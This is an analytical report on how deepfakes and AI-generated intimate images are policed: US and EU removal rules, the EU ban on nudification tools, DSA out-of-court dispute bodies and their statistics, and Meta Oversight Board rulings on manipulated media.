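All eight MEPs with live images were women, about one in 35 of the women in the Parliament. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 37 records may point to content that never existed, because sites use politicians' names to attract search traffic. "One in six" is therefore a fair measure of how many women these sites have targeted in some way, but not of how many appear in a deepfake. The count of eight is probably too low, because a search by name misses any fake that isn't labelled with the name.

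Shultz and colleagues also conclude that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. Their study cannot establish this, because they searched only sites already known for such material and did not compare them with large platforms. Grok's output on X is an obvious counterexample. But the legal consequence they draw is sound. The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large services, so a small site has few duties until somebody sends it a notice, and an anonymous operator abroad can ignore the notice.

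One finding does concern a very large service, Google, whose results for ten MEPs still included CFAKE, a deepfake site that authorities had seized almost four months earlier. The images were gone, but the results still linked the politicians' names to them. The researchers used Google's custom search tool, whose results can differ from those an ordinary user sees. They want search engines to remove a whole domain from results once authorities have seized it, so that victims don't have to request removal one address at a time.

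### Removal within 48 hours

In the United States, the Take It Down Act lets anyone whose intimate image appears online without their consent ask the platform to remove it, whether the image is real or AI-generated. The request does not need to come from an accredited flagger. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and its duplicates. This duty covers most websites and apps that offer a forum for users' content, including small ones, and each violation can cost $53,088. By contrast, the DSA sets no fixed deadline, even for a trusted flagger's notice.

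The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X among the companies that received reminder letters before the deadline. The FTC then warned 12 companies offering nudification tools that they appeared to lack a removal process, though it said in its template letter that this was not a formal finding. Some of these companies may argue that a tool which returns a picture privately to one user is not a forum for users' content, and operators abroad may not respond at all.

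Britain has also enacted a 48-hour rule, according to Shultz and colleagues. Its record is too short for a useful comparison.

A fixed deadline helps victims because a humiliating image does most of its damage early, but the deadline also makes false requests more effective. Someone might falsely claim to be the person in a lawful picture, or use the procedure against an embarrassing news photograph that is not intimate. The American law requires a signed request and a statement of good faith, but it does not require platforms to offer the uploader an appeal, and it protects platforms from liability if they remove a lawful image in good faith.

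The incentives are easy to put into numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a request is valid, *e* the chance that ignoring a valid request leads to a penalty, and *c* what the post is worth to the platform. Removing the post is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* × *e* × $53,088 > *c*.

Suppose a post is worth $5 to a platform. If every failure led to a penalty, the platform would save money by removing any post with more than a 0.01% chance of being illegal. If the FTC penalised only one failure in a thousand, the threshold would rise to about 9%. Either way, a platform that cares only about money would remove many posts that are probably lawful.

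A hotline reduces the risk of removing lawful images by having a trained person look first. That works for images of children, which an analyst can usually judge from the picture alone. It would work less well for images of adults, because an analyst cannot tell from the picture whether the person consented and would have to rely on the complainant's word, as the platform does. An appeal after removal, with the image hidden in the meantime, is the more practical protection. Outsiders will also need figures on wrongful removals. The FTC (2026) invites complaints about platforms that leave images up or offer no way to request removal, so those complaints will not show how many lawful images were removed.

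### The EU ban on nudification tools

Removal duties apply after somebody has made an image, but the EU has now banned some of the tools used to make such images. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system in the EU to create realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to create child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

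A provider can break the ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system intended for this purpose, such as an app that advertises undressing people in photographs. The second is to offer a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. People who use a system for lawful purposes do not break the ban, even if its provider has neglected the safeguards.

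The safeguards must also correct misuse that others report. If an outsider shows that a filter fails, the company's response therefore helps determine whether its product is legal. A hotline needs no accreditation to send such a report. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

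This ban defines an intimate image as one that shows exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts, or sexually explicit activity. The definition excludes partially nude pictures that show none of these, so an AI system that puts a stranger in an ordinary bikini does not break this ban. Many of the Grok images that caused the outcry in January would fall outside it, although other laws may cover them.

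The text follows much of what AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German campaign group, asked for in April. The group wanted a precise definition of consent, an exemption for depictions of people who do not exist, and liability only where safeguards are inadequate. It also warned against harming open-source development, and under the regulation, what counts as a reasonable safeguard depends partly on whether the system was released as open source. This is sensible because developers cannot control a model once others have downloaded it, but it also leaves an opening for people who build nudification tools from such models. Those builders would themselves be breaking the ban, but enforcing it against them would require identifying them.

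National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. On the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online that afternoon. Green MEPs, who want faster enforcement, commissioned the research from Agora Digital, but anyone can check whether a site loads. One day is too short to judge the regulators, although the operators had known since July that the ban was coming. The sites received more than 38 million visits in October, just over six million of them from the EU. An operator outside the EU could lose all its EU visitors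 and keep about five-sixths of its traffic. App stores and search engines have far more to lose in Europe, which makes them a better target for enforcement.

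## Appeals to independent dispute bodies

Hotlines and trusted flaggers deal with illegal content, but dispute bodies can also rule on content that breaks only a platform's own rules. In March 2026, for example, International Media Support (IMS), a media development non-profit, complained to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, about a fake newscast on TikTok. The video showed a newsreader talking about Russia launching missiles at Ukraine. The person who posted it had added an artificial voiceover and used AI to synchronise the voiceover with the newsreader's speech.

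TikTok had left the video up. Appeals Centre Europe ruled that it violated TikTok's policy on AI-generated content because it used a trusted news source to mislead people on a matter of public importance. According to the Centre's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026, TikTok had not implemented the ruling by mid-April and the video was still online. IMS had recently seen many similar videos about the war.

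The Centre was probably right, since the manipulation was obvious and the rule was TikTok's own. But a misleading newscast is lawful in many countries, so a trusted flagger there could not have reported it through its priority channel. IMS therefore had to rely on a body whose rulings TikTok could ignore.

### From complaint to decision

Article 21 of the DSA lets users dispute a platform's decision to restrict a post or an account, or its refusal to remove something they reported. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, they do not have to use the platform's own complaint system first. But Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Jahangir (2025), in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, that users should try the platform before coming to the Centre.

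The Centre first checks whether a dispute is eligible, meaning it falls within the Centre's scope and includes enough information. In the year to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, and about 12,400 were eligible. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, also turned away about half of its cases in 2025 (4,281 of 8,749).

For an eligible dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the content or, if the platform suspended an account, for the last post that allegedly broke the rules. The platform has 30 days to reply. If it sends nothing and the disputed post is still online, a reviewer can open the user's link. If the post is no longer online, only the platform has a copy, and the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

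When the Centre does have the content, a reviewer compares it with the platform's rules and passes difficult cases to a more senior colleague. The Centre sends its decision to both sides, and the platform chooses whether to implement it. The Centre took 65 days on average. That is far too slow for a fake newscast, because most of its viewers will probably see it within days. It may be acceptable to the Czech photographer who complained in December 2025 that Facebook had wrongly removed an artistic nude. Meta restored the picture in March.

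Some disputes end sooner because the platform concedes. User Rights forwards the complainant's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that this settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, although the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. The Centre has since introduced a similar option.

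### Why the Centre has two overturn rates

By the end of March 2026 the Centre had made 10,285 decisions on the year's eligible disputes. They cover all types of content, and the Centre does not count those about AI-generated content separately.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions | Share of reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% | 59% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% | 41% |
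| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% | – |

The Centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. If the default decisions also count as defeats for the platform, the rate becomes

(1,714 + 7,378) ÷ 10,285 = 88%.

The higher figure mostly measures how often platforms fail to send the disputed content. If *d* is the share of default decisions and *r* is the overturn rate among reviewed cases, the combined rate is *d* + (1 − *d*)*r*. This rate reaches 100% if platforms never send any content, even if all their decisions were correct.

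The 59% is a better measure of errors, but only among the cases that the Centre reviewed. People rarely dispute decisions they think are right, such as the removal of obvious spam. Let *e* be the share of all the platform's decisions that are wrong, and suppose that a wrong decision is *k* times as likely as a right one to reach a reviewer. The share of wrong decisions among the reviewed cases is then

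*r* = *ke* ÷ (*ke* + 1 − *e*).

Even if the Centre never makes a mistake, very different general error rates can produce the same 59%.

| General error rate | How many times likelier a wrong decision must be to reach review |
|---|---|
| 1% | 142 |
| 5% | 27 |
| 20% | 6 |

Nobody outside the platforms knows *k*, so nobody can work back from the Centre's figure to the general error rate.

The choice of cases also depends on who complains. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on online safety and media diversity supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre ruled for them 68% of the time. Without those cases, the overturn rate would have been about 54%. These organisations look for a particular kind of failure and presumably submit their stronger examples, so their cases are not a representative sample.

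Outcomes also vary widely with the subject of the dispute. The Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up, 52% of decisions to remove it and 35% of account suspensions. Among posts that users reported as misinformation, it overturned only 96 of 310 decisions, or 31%. IMS had reported the newscast as misinformation, so its win was unusual for that category, and someone who complains about a misleading AI video probably has less than a 59% chance of winning.

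Complaints about scams succeed much more often. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* describes more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left up suspected scams. The Centre found that the content broke the platforms' rules in 86% of them. One case involved an AI-generated "romance scam" on TikTok, in which a woman said she wanted a committed relationship. Another involved a Facebook deepfake of a Moldovan economic expert who promised viewers a return of 2,000%.

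These cases may help explain why the Centre's overturn rate has risen. *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (Appeals Centre Europe, 2026) covers October 2025 to September 2026, when the Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review. Fraud was the largest category of eligible disputes in the last six months of that period. The overall rate can therefore rise even if platforms moderate each type of content as well as before.

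### Comparison with internal appeals

Platforms reverse far fewer decisions in their own appeals than dispute bodies do. Again, all these figures cover online content in general.

| Decisions | Who reviewed them | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 165 million appeals, two years to February 2026 | Platforms | 30% |
| 45.3 million complaints, second half of 2025 | Platforms | 39% |
| More than 1,800 disputes, first half of 2025 | Dispute bodies | 52% |
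| 7,770 disputes, second half of 2025 | Dispute bodies | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre cases with the content | Appeals Centre | 59% |
| All Appeals Centre decisions | Appeals Centre | 88% |
| User Rights cases with full legal review, 2025 | User Rights | 72.1% |
| All concluded User Rights cases, 2025 | User Rights | 84.4% |

The 30% figure comes from the European Commission, and the 52% figure comes from Pingen (2026), *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Both figures for the second half of 2025 come from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's analysis of very large platforms' own reports.

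Maynard's 39% leaves out 17.8 million complaints about Google Search, because Google did not disclose how they ended. If Google rejected them all, the rate is 28%. The 39% is also an average across companies whose rates vary widely, from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Restoring a wrongly removed product listing is quite different from reconsidering a political video.

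Internal appeals are quick and free, so they attract many weak complaints as well as strong ones, which lowers the reversal rate. The platform also reviews its own decisions. Some mistakes never enter the figures because users cannot find a way to complain. HateAid found that incomplete feedback and missing reference numbers made decisions hard to follow up, and that some platforms it tested had no internal complaint procedure in certain cases.

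Platforms can also suspend people who repeatedly submit unfounded complaints. YouTube did so about 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard. These suspensions may deter unfounded complaints, but YouTube alone decides which complaints are unfounded. It also reverses its decisions in a smaller share of complaints than any other large social platform.

Easier procedures could change the rate even if the quality of moderation stays the same. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to simplify reports and appeals on Facebook and Instagram. Users should then be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20.

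User Rights' 84.4% is more comparable to the Centre's 88% than to the Centre's 59%, because both of the higher figures include cases that ended without a full review. Of User Rights' decisions on restricted content, 66% rested on missing information that the platform should have supplied, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant. In cases with a substantive legal review, the rate was 72.1%. Five people wrote the article that reports these figures. Two work for User Rights and three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Both organisations would benefit from a larger dispute system.

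Platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 probably also count default decisions, which would explain the 85.5%. Very few people take a dispute to an outside body. Platforms recorded 14,989 such disputes in those six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided.

If a platform has already corrected its plainest mistakes after internal appeals, the remaining disputes should be harder, and outside bodies should overturn fewer decisions. Dispute bodies still rule against platforms in more than half the cases they review, which suggests that internal appeals miss many errors. This isn't proof, because people with strong cases may also be more willing to continue to an outside body.

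### Missing content and the platforms' objections

About two-thirds of the Centre's default decisions concerned suspended accounts. It received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, although users had provided the details the platforms had agreed were sufficient. In other cases a platform sent only the short biography from the user's profile, which is almost useless for deciding whether a post broke the rules.

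A default decision is not much use to the account's owner. It establishes that the platform sent nothing, but it gives the platform no argument for restoring the account and, unlike a court's default judgment, does not bind it. A platform can withhold the content, avoid a reasoned ruling and leave the suspension in place, so it has little to lose by staying silent.

Other dispute bodies report milder versions of the same problem. According to Eder and colleagues, Austria's RTR found that a complicated process for registering with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. The Hungarian body had a dedicated interface with the platform that dominated its caseload, but the interface had technical problems throughout 2025. These delays seem to come more from poor engineering than from a refusal to take part.

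In the Centre's first ten months, YouTube supplied it with no content, and the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). A YouTube spokesperson defended the refusal, saying that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, and pointed to YouTube's own appeals system, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

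Sending a removed video to an outside company carries a real privacy risk, because the video may show people who have nothing to do with the dispute and the extra copy could leak. But Hughes told Jahangir that the Centre complies with EU data protection law and had signed data-sharing agreements with Meta, Pinterest and TikTok in much less time than the year it had spent talking to YouTube. He called YouTube's explanation "disingenuous". Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said in the same interview that large platforms have used data protection as an excuse before.

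The Centre and YouTube have since finalised an agreement, and YouTube has sent its first pieces of content. The agreement should have removed the obstacle, but between October 2025 and September 2026 Google supplied only two of the more than 850 items that the Centre requested. Privacy cannot explain most of that shortfall unless the agreement left some of Google's objections unresolved. Having an internal appeals system does not justify the shortfall either, because the DSA also gives users the right to an outside opinion.

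Platforms also argue that some disputes fall outside Article 21. YouTube says the DSA does not cover comments, and some platforms say the same of suspensions for repeatedly posting content that may break their rules. The Centre rejects both arguments. Still, the boundary is uncertain even for dispute bodies. The Hungarian body refused cases in which a platform had suspended an account after a hack, because it could not identify a separate decision to challenge. About half of User Rights' inadmissible cases fell outside Article 21.

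The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026, lists five problem areas: eligibility, the exchange of information, fees, implementation, and what platforms tell users about their right to an outside appeal. The study, which the Commission commissioned externally, draws on legal analysis and consultations with dispute bodies, platforms and regulators. It does not assess whether any platform has broken the law, so the disagreement over scope remains for regulators or courts to settle.

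### How often platforms obey

User Rights systematically asks platforms whether they implemented its decisions. According to Eder and colleagues, 64.9% of its cases ended with the platform treating the content as User Rights recommended. The rate was nearly 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

That measure includes early concessions and cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. A separate measure counts only how often complainants got what they wanted. The rates were 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. This measure is more useful to somebody deciding whether to complain, though a complainant can fail because the platform ignored a ruling or because the complaint was wrong.

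The Centre has no comparable figures because platforms do not consistently tell it what they do. In the disputes from the three organisations, it sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions, about 680 of them against the platforms. It knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. They rejected the rest or did not respond. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the Centre reviewed 20 racist comments on Instagram and ruled against Meta on every one, but several of the comments stayed up.

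TikTok's good record at User Rights is hard to reconcile with its response to the Ukrainian newscast. The company may be more willing to restore posts than to remove them, or more willing to correct itself early in a dispute than after losing one. The published averages do not show which explanation is right.

A platform that studies a ruling and explains why it disagrees probably meets its duty to engage in good faith. A platform that ignores hundreds of rulings is much less likely to meet it. In October 2026, the Commission held a workshop with very large platforms and national coordinators on how platforms apply Article 21. The platforms, coordinators and dispute bodies are also working on recommended practices.

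Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that even decisions that platforms ignore are useful, because together they reveal recurring failures. The Centre gave the Commission and the national coordinators examples for their report on systemic risks, and the DSA lists implementing such decisions among the ways a very large service can reduce those risks. Regulators should use the pattern carefully, because it depends on where people have looked for problems. If three organisations actively report hate speech on a platform and nobody systematically reports scams, hate speech can seem to be the platform's worst failing.

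### What deepfake victims can appeal

During the year to March 2026, the Centre did not accept disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts, copyright or child sexual abuse material. It also does not decide whether content is illegal. In *Certified Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Bodies*, Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that certified the Centre in September 2024, limits the Centre's expertise to platforms' terms and conditions.

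Which rules the Centre covers matters to people who appear in deepfakes, because the same fake can raise several issues. Suppose somebody creates an account in a nurse's name and fills it with AI-generated pictures of her. If she reports the account for impersonation, the Centre cannot help her. If one picture is sexual, she could report it under the platform's rules on nudity or harassment, which the Centre does cover. The reviewer would then decide whether the picture breaks those rules, not whether it violates her legal rights.

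A doctor whose face appears in a fake medicine advertisement has had a better chance of a successful appeal since December 2025, when the Centre began accepting disputes about fraud. A ruling against the advertisement would protect viewers from the scam and help the doctor only incidentally. For images of children, hotlines are a better route than the Centre.

A newer body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), covers part of the gap. It began accepting disputes on 8 September and decides whether content, including deepfakes and breaches of privacy, is illegal. It is a subsidiary of Impress, a British press regulator, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Private firm to adjudicate on disputes under DSA* (2026). The nurse could go there if the platform refused to remove her pictures, but the body is too new to have a meaningful record.

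### Fees and competition for complainants

*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that all eleven certified dispute bodies were free for users by September 2026, and that platforms paid the fees whether they won or lost. The DSA allows bodies to charge users a small fee, refundable if the user wins. But users choose the body, so a body that charges them loses business to its competitors. The Centre announced a €5 fee and never collected it, an Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary abolished a fee of about €10 in March 2026.

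A refundable fee discourages weak complaints without costing strong complainants much. With a €10 fee, someone with a 90% chance of winning risks an average loss of €1, whereas someone with a 10% chance risks €9. The experiment behind the original proposal, which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, relied on such a fee. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and an outside dispute process made the provider's decisions more accurate. Complainants paid a fee that was "not negligible". The provider refunded the fee and paid for the process only if it lost, and the rulings were binding.

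The EU's system has neither feature in practice, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether that system works. Sullivan and colleagues, who facilitate a working group of platforms through an industry partnership, conclude that the present fees reward quantity over quality. Platforms would like to pay for fewer disputes, but the group's reasoning about competition is sound, and the disappearance of three planned or actual user fees supports it. However, even a €10 fee might deter a victim who doubts that the platform will obey the ruling.

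The platforms' fees also create a financial incentive. ABC News' *Facebook, YouTube and TikTok users in Europe get forum* reported at the Centre's launch that it would charge platforms €95 a case. At that price, the year's 10,285 decisions would have brought in about €977,000, including roughly €700,000 for default decisions if the Centre charged the full fee for those. Default decisions take less work than reviews, so a body interested only in money would not mind if platforms supplied no content. But the Centre has publicly pressed platforms to supply more.

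Dispute bodies also have a reason to please complainants. An organisation that files hundreds of disputes can take them elsewhere if it keeps losing, so a body known for siding with users might attract more cases and fees. A high overturn rate is also good publicity. The Centre's results are evidence against a crude bias of this kind, since it sided with the platform in 41% of reviewed cases and in 69% of those about misinformation left online. A subtler bias towards users in doubtful cases would be hard to detect without a second, independent review of the same posts.

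Impress announced that platforms will pay the costs "for decisions found against them". If that means they pay nothing when they win, Impress earns money only by ruling for users. Sullivan and colleagues write that platforms pay whether they win or lose, so the announcement may be badly worded.

### The Centre's money from Meta

Suspicion about the Centre has mostly concerned the opposite bias, towards Meta. The Centre began with a $15 million grant from the Oversight Board Trust (ABC News gave the sum as €15 million). Meta set up and funded the Trust to support the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions. Hughes was previously the Board's director. When the Centre launched, the Oversight Board said in a statement that the grant was a one-off payment and that the Centre was a separate legal entity.

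For *Vying for the Scales*, Gradoni and Ortolani (2025) obtained part of the Irish regulator's file on the Centre through a freedom of information request. The file shows that three trustees of the Oversight Board Trust were the Centre's founding directors and appointed its chief executive. The regulator accepted this partly because the three would be non-executive directors without a role in individual cases. It also required the Centre to appoint four more directors with no links to Meta or other platforms, who would outnumber the three trustees.

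The majority is weaker than it looks. The Centre's rules require at least 66% of the directors to be present at a general board meeting, rounded up to a whole number. With seven directors, that is

0.66 × 7 = 4.62, or five people.

The four unconnected directors therefore cannot hold such a meeting unless at least one of the other three attends. The three could block decisions by all staying away, though they could not outvote the four. Gradoni and Ortolani also note that the chief executive can dismiss case reviewers for poor performance, so the people who choose the chief executive indirectly influence the reviewers.

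The Centre has overturned Meta's decisions slightly more often than other companies', which is the opposite of what would be expected if Meta had bought favourable treatment. Among reviewed disputes about content left online, the Centre overturned 64% of decisions by Facebook and Instagram, compared with 60% by TikTok and YouTube. For removed content, the rates were 52% for Meta's platforms and 49% for TikTok. The mix of cases differs between companies, so a small bias could still be present, but these figures don't suggest a large one. The Centre has also openly criticised Meta for withholding content.

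Meta could also have benefited from the Centre's low fees. Gradoni and Ortolani report that the Centre charged platforms much less than its competitors did, probably because of the grant. A cheap dispute body that checks decisions much as the platforms' own contractors do would suit any large platform, even if it were impartial in every case. Its low fees could also put pressure on bodies that spend more on legal reasoning, since they have no start-up grant to cover their costs. Users had little chance of weighing this when they chose a body, because by March 2025 the Centre had removed all references to Meta from its website.

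### Platform rules or law

The Centre's reviewers ask whether a platform applied its own rules correctly. Human rights standards matter mainly in difficult cases that reach a senior reviewer, who uses them to interpret the platform's rules. User Rights bases its decisions on EU law and, where relevant, German law, and takes freedom of expression and other fundamental rights into account. Gradoni and Ortolani, who read a couple of its decisions, compare them to short court judgments.

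These approaches can lead to different results for the same post. Suppose a user posts an obviously satirical deepfake of a minister, and the platform removes it under a rule that bans all altered videos of politicians. A body that follows the rule closely would uphold the removal. One that starts from freedom of expression might tell the platform to restore the video. Each would have applied its own standard correctly, so the outcome could depend on which body the user chose.

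The fake newscast could produce the reverse. TikTok's rules prohibited it, so the Centre ruled against leaving it online. A body that considered only whether the video was illegal might well have found no law requiring TikTok to remove it. This is one reason not to read the gap between the Centre's 59% and User Rights' 72.1% as a difference in strictness.

Leerssen told Jahangir that applying platform rules is enough in many cases because the platform has made an obvious mistake. He gave the example of Meta treating a photograph of onions as sexual content. Platform rules also apply across the EU, which makes rulings more consistent between countries. But the platforms write these rules themselves, so if one stopped banning misleading AI videos, the Centre would have much less basis for a ruling like the one on the newscast, however harmful the video.

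Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to pay due regard to fundamental rights when they enforce their terms, so a dispute body that ignores those rights arguably applies the terms incorrectly. It is less clear how far a dispute body should go in overriding a platform's rules to protect those rights. The body is not a court or a party to the contract, and its decisions may be hard to predict if it sets rules aside in the name of free expression.

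A user who loses under the platform's rules may be able to try again at another dispute body. Article 21 lets a platform refuse to engage when a dispute body has already resolved the same dispute, but Gradoni and Ortolani argue that this should not prevent a new complaint based on human rights, because the legal grounds differ. *The New Era of Online Platform Dispute Settlement* (2026) warns that differences in procedure could also produce inconsistent outcomes, and recommends common procedural standards. Shared deadlines and forms would make the bodies easier to use, but the satirist would still need to know which ones put freedom of expression above the platform's rules.

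## Meta's Oversight Board and manipulated media

Meta rarely acts on rulings from the dispute bodies that EU law provides for, but it carries out the decisions of the Oversight Board, which it set up. The Board covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It falls between self-policing and independent oversight, because Meta funds it and defined its powers but cannot overrule it on an individual post.

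### How the Board works

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called for a "supreme court" to settle difficult cases. According to AFP's *Zuckerberg: new Facebook panel can overrule him* (2019), the Oversight Board's charter made its decisions binding even on him. The company picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other founding members with them. Since then, a Board committee has selected candidates, and the trustees who manage the Board's money have formally appointed them. The Board had 20 members in July 2026.

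People who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the Oversight Board, whether they posted the content or reported it. Meta can also refer cases. The Board decides which cases to hear, guided by its *Strategic Priorities*, which include automation and AI. Meta then reviews the post again. If Meta admits a mistake, the Board can issue a short summary decision. Otherwise, the Board normally writes a full decision. It also has a faster procedure for emergencies.

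A Board ruling binds Meta only on the post in question, though the company says it also acts on identical posts in the same context when it can. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it may reject them.

### The 2024 decisions

The Board's most influential ruling on manipulated media concerned a video made without AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip edited so that President Joe Biden seemed to touch his adult granddaughter's chest. In the original footage, he was placing an "I Voted" sticker on her shirt. Meta left the clip up because its rule covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said.

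In February 2024 the Board upheld that decision but criticised the rule. According to Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Board recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio, invented actions and every method of editing, that it define the harms it wanted to prevent, and that it label manipulated media instead of removing it when the content broke no other rule. Meta accepted all three recommendations in April.

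The Board did not think labels were enough for sexual images. In July 2024 it decided two cases about explicit AI images resembling female public figures, one from India and one from the United States. Meta had removed the American image but left the Indian one on Instagram until the Board intervened, according to Chan (2024), in *Meta's Oversight Board says deepfake policies need update*. The Board ruled that both images had to be removed. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* explains that the harm comes from people sharing and viewing such images, which a label does not stop. The Board also wanted Meta to replace "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in its rules with consent-based wording that clearly covered AI.

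Meta has also removed too much. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) concerns a mocking picture that Meta removed as sexual and later restored. The company conceded that pinching someone's nipple through their clothes did not count as sexual activity under its rules.

### Advertising and elections in 2025

In 2025 the Board issued its first decision on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). It overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video that used the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário to promote an online game. Meta already banned fake celebrity endorsements used for fraud, but it did not let its ordinary reviewers enforce the ban, partly for fear of removing genuine endorsements. The Board recommended giving these reviewers signs to look for. This was practical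 advice because a specialist team cannot keep up with scammers who produce advertisements in bulk.

Political videos exposed a different problem, which was that Meta's labels seldom reached them. The company has three.

- "AI Info" appears automatically when Meta finds provenance data in a still image, or when the uploader declares that AI was used.
- "High Risk" is for altered content that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it.
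- "High Risk AI" is for content that meets the same test and shows reliable signs of AI. It also needs a decision by those teams.

A case about an alleged recording of a plan to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan showed that Meta could not automatically label audio or video. It relied on uploaders to disclose that their content was manipulated.

In November 2025 the Board ruled on a video about Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, whom his country had sent to the International Criminal Court in The Hague that March. Someone had added chants of "Duterte" to footage of a protest in Serbia so that it looked like a rally for him in the Netherlands. About 100,000 people saw it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave the video up, but the Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video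 Should Have High-Risk Label* faults the company for not labelling it and recommends that Meta publicly explain its labels. Four months later, the only detailed public description of the labels was still in the Board's decisions.

### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, published in March 2026, describes in unusual detail how Meta's checks failed.

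Six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. On the first day, a classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because Meta flags more content than they can handle. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP had already debunked a very similar video from TikTok. Meta applies such findings only to identical and nearly identical copies, and the text on the Facebook version may have prevented a match.

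Meta defended its decision even after the Board took the case in November. It argued that the video was unlikely to contribute to imminent physical harm, and that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. The Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video, but ruled that Meta should have given it the "High Risk AI" label.

By then the original video was gone and could not be labelled. The Board had asked who was behind the page, which led Meta to investigate and disable three accounts for violations that included a false identity and engagement abuse, and the page was removed as a result. In this case the Board's questions achieved more than its binding ruling. The Board also found several other versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post, none of them labelled.

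The Board added seven recommendations. Mansour's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* describes Meta's reply, which came on 8 May, one day before its deadline.

| What the Board asked for | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Crisis enforcement that does not depend on tips from partners | Already part of its work |
| Visible Content Credentials, better detection tools, and provenance data and watermarks on Meta AI's output | Partly implemented |
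| More frequent "High Risk" labels, and published penalties for undeclared AI content | Assessing feasibility |

Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, points out that Meta has been assessing a few earlier recommendations for more than two years. Meta's answer on crisis enforcement is also hard to reconcile with the Haifa case, in which the company said it did not act partly because no partner had warned it. In July Meta signed the EU's code of practice, which commits it to combining metadata and watermarks, a recommendation from the Board that it had only partly accepted. A legal deadline probably influenced that decision more than the Board's advice did.

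### Deepfakes of less famous women in 2026

Three more decisions in 2026 concerned women who had far less power than a president or a film star to get a fake removed. In June, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a sexualised Instagram video, reportedly made with AI, that impersonated a woman who was not a public figure. Moon (2026) reports in *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* that the Board's recommendations aimed to make reporting easier and more effective for ordinary people.

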